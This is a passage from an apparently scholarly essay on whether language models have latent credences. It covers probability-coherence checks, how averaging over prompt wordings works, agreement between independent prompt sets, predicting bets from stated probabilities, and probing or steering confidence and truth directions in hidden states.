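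The repair also lowers the Brier loss by the same amount whether the statement is true or false. Summed over the statement and its negation, the loss falls from 0.34 to 0.32 if the statement is true and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it is false. Hofweber and colleagues cite a general theorem of this kind, which the philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998. For any credences that break the laws of probability, some credences that obey them have a lower Brier loss however the facts turn out. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a believer who aims at truth ought to have additive credences, not that every believer has them. Someone with credences of 0.7 in a statement and 0.5 in its negation is irrational but still has credences. A violation is therefore evidence against having coherent credences, but only weak evidence against having credences at all.

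Passing the test isn't decisive either, because random number generators can come close. If 15 generators produce numbers for the statement and another 15 for its negation, both averages are usually near 0.5. Their sum differs from 1 by about 0.084 on average, compared with 0.333 for a single pair of generators. A constant answer of 0.5 passes perfectly. The experimenter should also check that statements with higher averages have negations with lower ones. The generators fail this check because their numbers for the two are unrelated.

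Recent models pass the simplest checks. When Potash asked seven models, in separate conversations, for the probabilities of a set of exclusive possibilities, the median total for every model was within 0.02 of 1. This looks better than the finding by Freedman and Toni (2025), as reported in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), that models cannot report credences that satisfy basic axioms of probability. But a model can also get additive answers by calculating. All seven models gave nearly consistent answers on most of Potash's artificial problems that stated every number, where competent calculation is enough.

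The more revealing problems gave evidence in words, such as "most sources are careful", so the models had to supply their own numbers. On the hardest of these, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answer differed from the answer implied by its other probabilities by 0.16 in log-odds, and Claude Haiku 5.5's differed by 0.80. Near a probability of 0.5, those gaps are about 4 and 19 percentage points. Consistency on these problems is better evidence of a latent credence than consistency in arithmetic, though a model could still achieve it by translating "most" into the same number every time.

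### Agreement between independently designed sets of prompts

If a model's answers reflect a latent credence, two sets of prompts written independently should lead to the same value. One team could write yes-or-no questions and the other could ask for percentages, with each putting several hundred statements to the model in, say, 15 wordings and averaging the results for each statement. *Mapping from Meaning* and similar experiments do not test this, because a larger sample from one set of paraphrases still has whatever biases that set has.

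The credence equation makes a definite prediction for this experiment. Suppose single answers from the two sets have a correlation of r across statements. If every answer is the credence plus an independent error, and the errors are of equal size, then a share r of the variance in the answers comes from the credence and 1 − r from error. Averaging n answers divides the error variance by n, so the correlation between the two averages should be

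r / (r + (1 − r)/n).

With r = 0.35 and n = 15, the predicted correlation is 0.89. If the correlation instead levelled off at 0.5, at least one set of prompts would be measuring something other than the shared credence, even if it measured that thing precisely.

A high correlation could also arise because both averages follow the facts. Calculating the correlation separately for true and false statements would show whether the two sets of averages also agree on which false statements get higher probabilities. Even then, the agreement could come from misconceptions that are common in training text, so a second model is needed as a control. If one team's averages for the first model predict the other team's averages for the second model just as well as they predict its averages for the first, the agreement isn't evidence of a credence particular to either model. This control matters because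 different models' forecasting errors are often strongly correlated.

No study in this literature seems to have compared independently written prompt sets in this way, but some have compared formats. Kumaran and colleagues' two measures of confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. A single credence measured with a lot of noise could produce that correlation. Testing this would require averaging each measure over many wordings to see whether the correlation rises as predicted.

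The results for other quantities are discouraging. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) asked models what tax they would accept in nine scenarios. When asked for a maximum, one model, Haiku, gave median answers ranging from $575 to $1,650 a year. In a referendum on a fixed amount, it voted for a $3,000 tax every time, even with a lower stated income. Letting it reason before naming a maximum multiplied its answers by 2.8. The paper also notes that re-analysing the same answers with different statistical methods is a weak test of agreement, because the methods all share the same data. These experiments concern willingness to pay, and most used older models, but they show how easily the format can determine the number a model gives.

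A model can describe itself consistently without behaving as it describes. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) measured personality traits and found correlations of 0.927 to 0.995 between halves of its questionnaire, after a standard correction for length, but the models' descriptions of themselves did not match their behaviour. Two sets of prompts that both ask for opinions could likewise agree without either measuring a state that guides the model's choices.

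### Predicting choices in new tasks

Credences are supposed to guide action, so an average that measures one should help to predict what the model does. An experimenter could average a model's stated probabilities over many wordings and then, in fresh conversations, offer the model bets or ask it to make decisions about the same cases. The experimenter could then test whether the average predicts these choices better than the probability the model states in response to the best single prompt.

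The average has to be compared with the best prompt because the ambiguity decomposition applies here too. If y is 1 when the model accepts a bet and 0 when it declines, the average's squared error in predicting y is lower than its members' average squared error by exactly the dispersion. Averaging the random number generators would also produce this improvement. To exclude it, the experimenter should choose the best prompt on separate cases, recalibrate both predictors, and compare how well they rank accepted bets above declined ones.

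Smolin and Wilder's results are the strongest evidence so far that one number can predict many choices. They tested their hidden number on unfamiliar prompts as well as familiar ones. For example, they fitted their statistical model to decisions presented with a probability threshold or with the costs of different mistakes, then used it to predict decisions presented as bets. They also fitted it in two fields and tested it in the third. For the most capable language models, the predictions ranked the cases almost perfectly. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate, and these models often accepted bets only at higher probabilities than those at which they made equivalent decisions.

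But the same experiment gives little support to prompt averaging. For the best models, a single stated probability achieved more than 90% of the predictive performance of the hidden number inferred from all the other answers. If those models have credences, one good prompt measures them nearly as well as fifteen. For weaker models, a single prompt was a much poorer guide, so combining answers could help more. But their hidden number was also less closely related to their actions, which makes the evidence that they have credences weaker.

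The details of the cases might also explain these predictions. If a model gives older patients a higher probability of kidney disease and also recommends screening them more often, a single number will predict both answers even if each depends directly on age. The experimenter could test for this by checking whether the patient's details, or another model's probabilities, predict the choices equally well. Kumaran and colleagues made a similar check with GPT-4o. They compared how much the model's confidence, the difficulty of each question, the ease of finding relevant information and the features of the question's wording affected whether the model declined to answer. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of any other factor.

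Another test is whether a model's decisions contain knowledge that its reports leave out. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, argue that if a reported probability is the belief behind a decision, then the decision should provide no extra information about the truth once we know the report. They tried to predict patients' diagnoses from a model's reports alone, then from its reports and decisions together. Adding the decisions improved the predictions, so the reports had left out some information, but the improvement was small for the strongest models.

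This method could test whether averaging recovers the credence behind a decision. If a report is that credence plus noise, the decision will contain information that the report has lost. Averaging reports over more wordings should then reduce this extra information towards zero. If some of it remains however many wordings the experimenter adds, the average is converging on something other than the credence behind the decision.

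The extra information could also be zero because the model has no belief. Yamin and colleagues note that an agent that reports random probabilities and acts at random would pass, so they also require that, as the reported probability rises, the choices shift systematically towards actions that are better if the statement is true. An average that met both conditions would be a serious candidate for a credence. But an average would not help explain the model's behaviour if it added nothing to what the case and the best prompt already predict about the model's choices.

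### Altering an internal quantity

An experimenter could look for Keeling and Street's missing mechanism inside the network. A probe could be trained to predict the average answer from the model's hidden states under half of the wordings. If the mechanism exists, the probe should give nearly the same value for each statement under the other half. Liu and Chu's finding that the hidden states of paraphrases move apart doesn't rule this out, since two states can differ in most respects and still agree in one.

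The experimenter would then alter that quantity. Raising it for the Danube statement should raise the probability of "Yes" under every wording and lower it for the negation. It should also make the model more likely to bet on the statement, without changing its answers about unrelated statements. Testing the negation would rule out a direction that merely made the model say "Yes", since that would raise the probability of "Yes" for both the statement and its negation.

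Kumaran and colleagues carried out part of this programme on Gemma 3 27B. They found a direction in the hidden states that separated questions on which the model strongly preferred answering over declining from questions on which it only barely preferred answering. The model declined 28.2% of the time without intervention. When they pushed the hidden states along this direction, it declined 66.5% of the time at the low-confidence extreme and 7.0% at the high-confidence extreme. About two-thirds of the effect came from a shift in probability from declining to the substantive answers, and about a quarter came from a change in how readily the model declined at a given level of confidence.

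This is good evidence that something like confidence affects the model's behaviour, but weaker evidence for a latent credence. The researchers defined the direction by contrasting answering with declining, so it may partly represent willingness to answer. They also applied the same direction to every question, under the prompt they had used to find it. A credence about the Danube would have to concern the Danube in particular and still affect the model's behaviour under other wordings.

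Their probes also suggest that one number may not be enough to describe a model's confidence. Hidden states just before the answer explained 58% of the variance in confidence measured from token probabilities and 39% of the variance in confidence rated in words, and the two explained parts were largely separate. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that each measure captures only part of a multidimensional state. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) likewise found that stated confidence reflects more than token probabilities. The model had already stored a representation of confidence near the end of its answer, before anyone asked for a rating, and altering it raised or lowered the rating. A defender of latent credences could take one component of such a state to be the credence, but would need to explain why the others also affect the model's choices.

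Research on truth directions comes closer to individual statements. A truth direction is a line in the space of hidden states along which true and false statements separate. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), pushing hidden states along these directions reversed the models' true-or-false labels in almost all cases, with or without added context, except in Qwen. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical variations and question answering, though not all models had consistent truth directions. But in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), adding an instruction to judge whether a statement was correct changed the directions the probes learned, and the probes performed at chance on some tasks that required counting.

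Patterns in training text could explain truth directions without reference to belief. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model can predict text better by keeping track of which kind of passage it is reading. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) develops this hypothesis, which predicts that after several false sentences, the truth direction will make the model less likely to give the correct answer. A quantity that behaved this way would track the reliability of the passage more than the model's credence in the statement.

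Any internal quantity that affects a model's answer also affects its token probabilities, so changing that quantity might only change the next word. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) studied how models represent the hidden state of a process that generates text. Part of that representation corresponds to the next-token probabilities. The researchers therefore also altered the representation in a direction that left those probabilities unchanged, and still found a distinctive effect on the model's later representations. An experimenter looking for a credence could similarly change the quantity without changing the answer to the current prompt, then check whether answers to other wordings and bets change.

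If altering the probed quantity also changed the model's answers under other wordings, by similar amounts and only for the relevant statement, a latent credence would be a much better explanation than a mixture of separate associations. If the alteration worked only under the wording used to build the probe, each wording would probably have its own internal quantity, and the average over wordings might not correspond to any of them.
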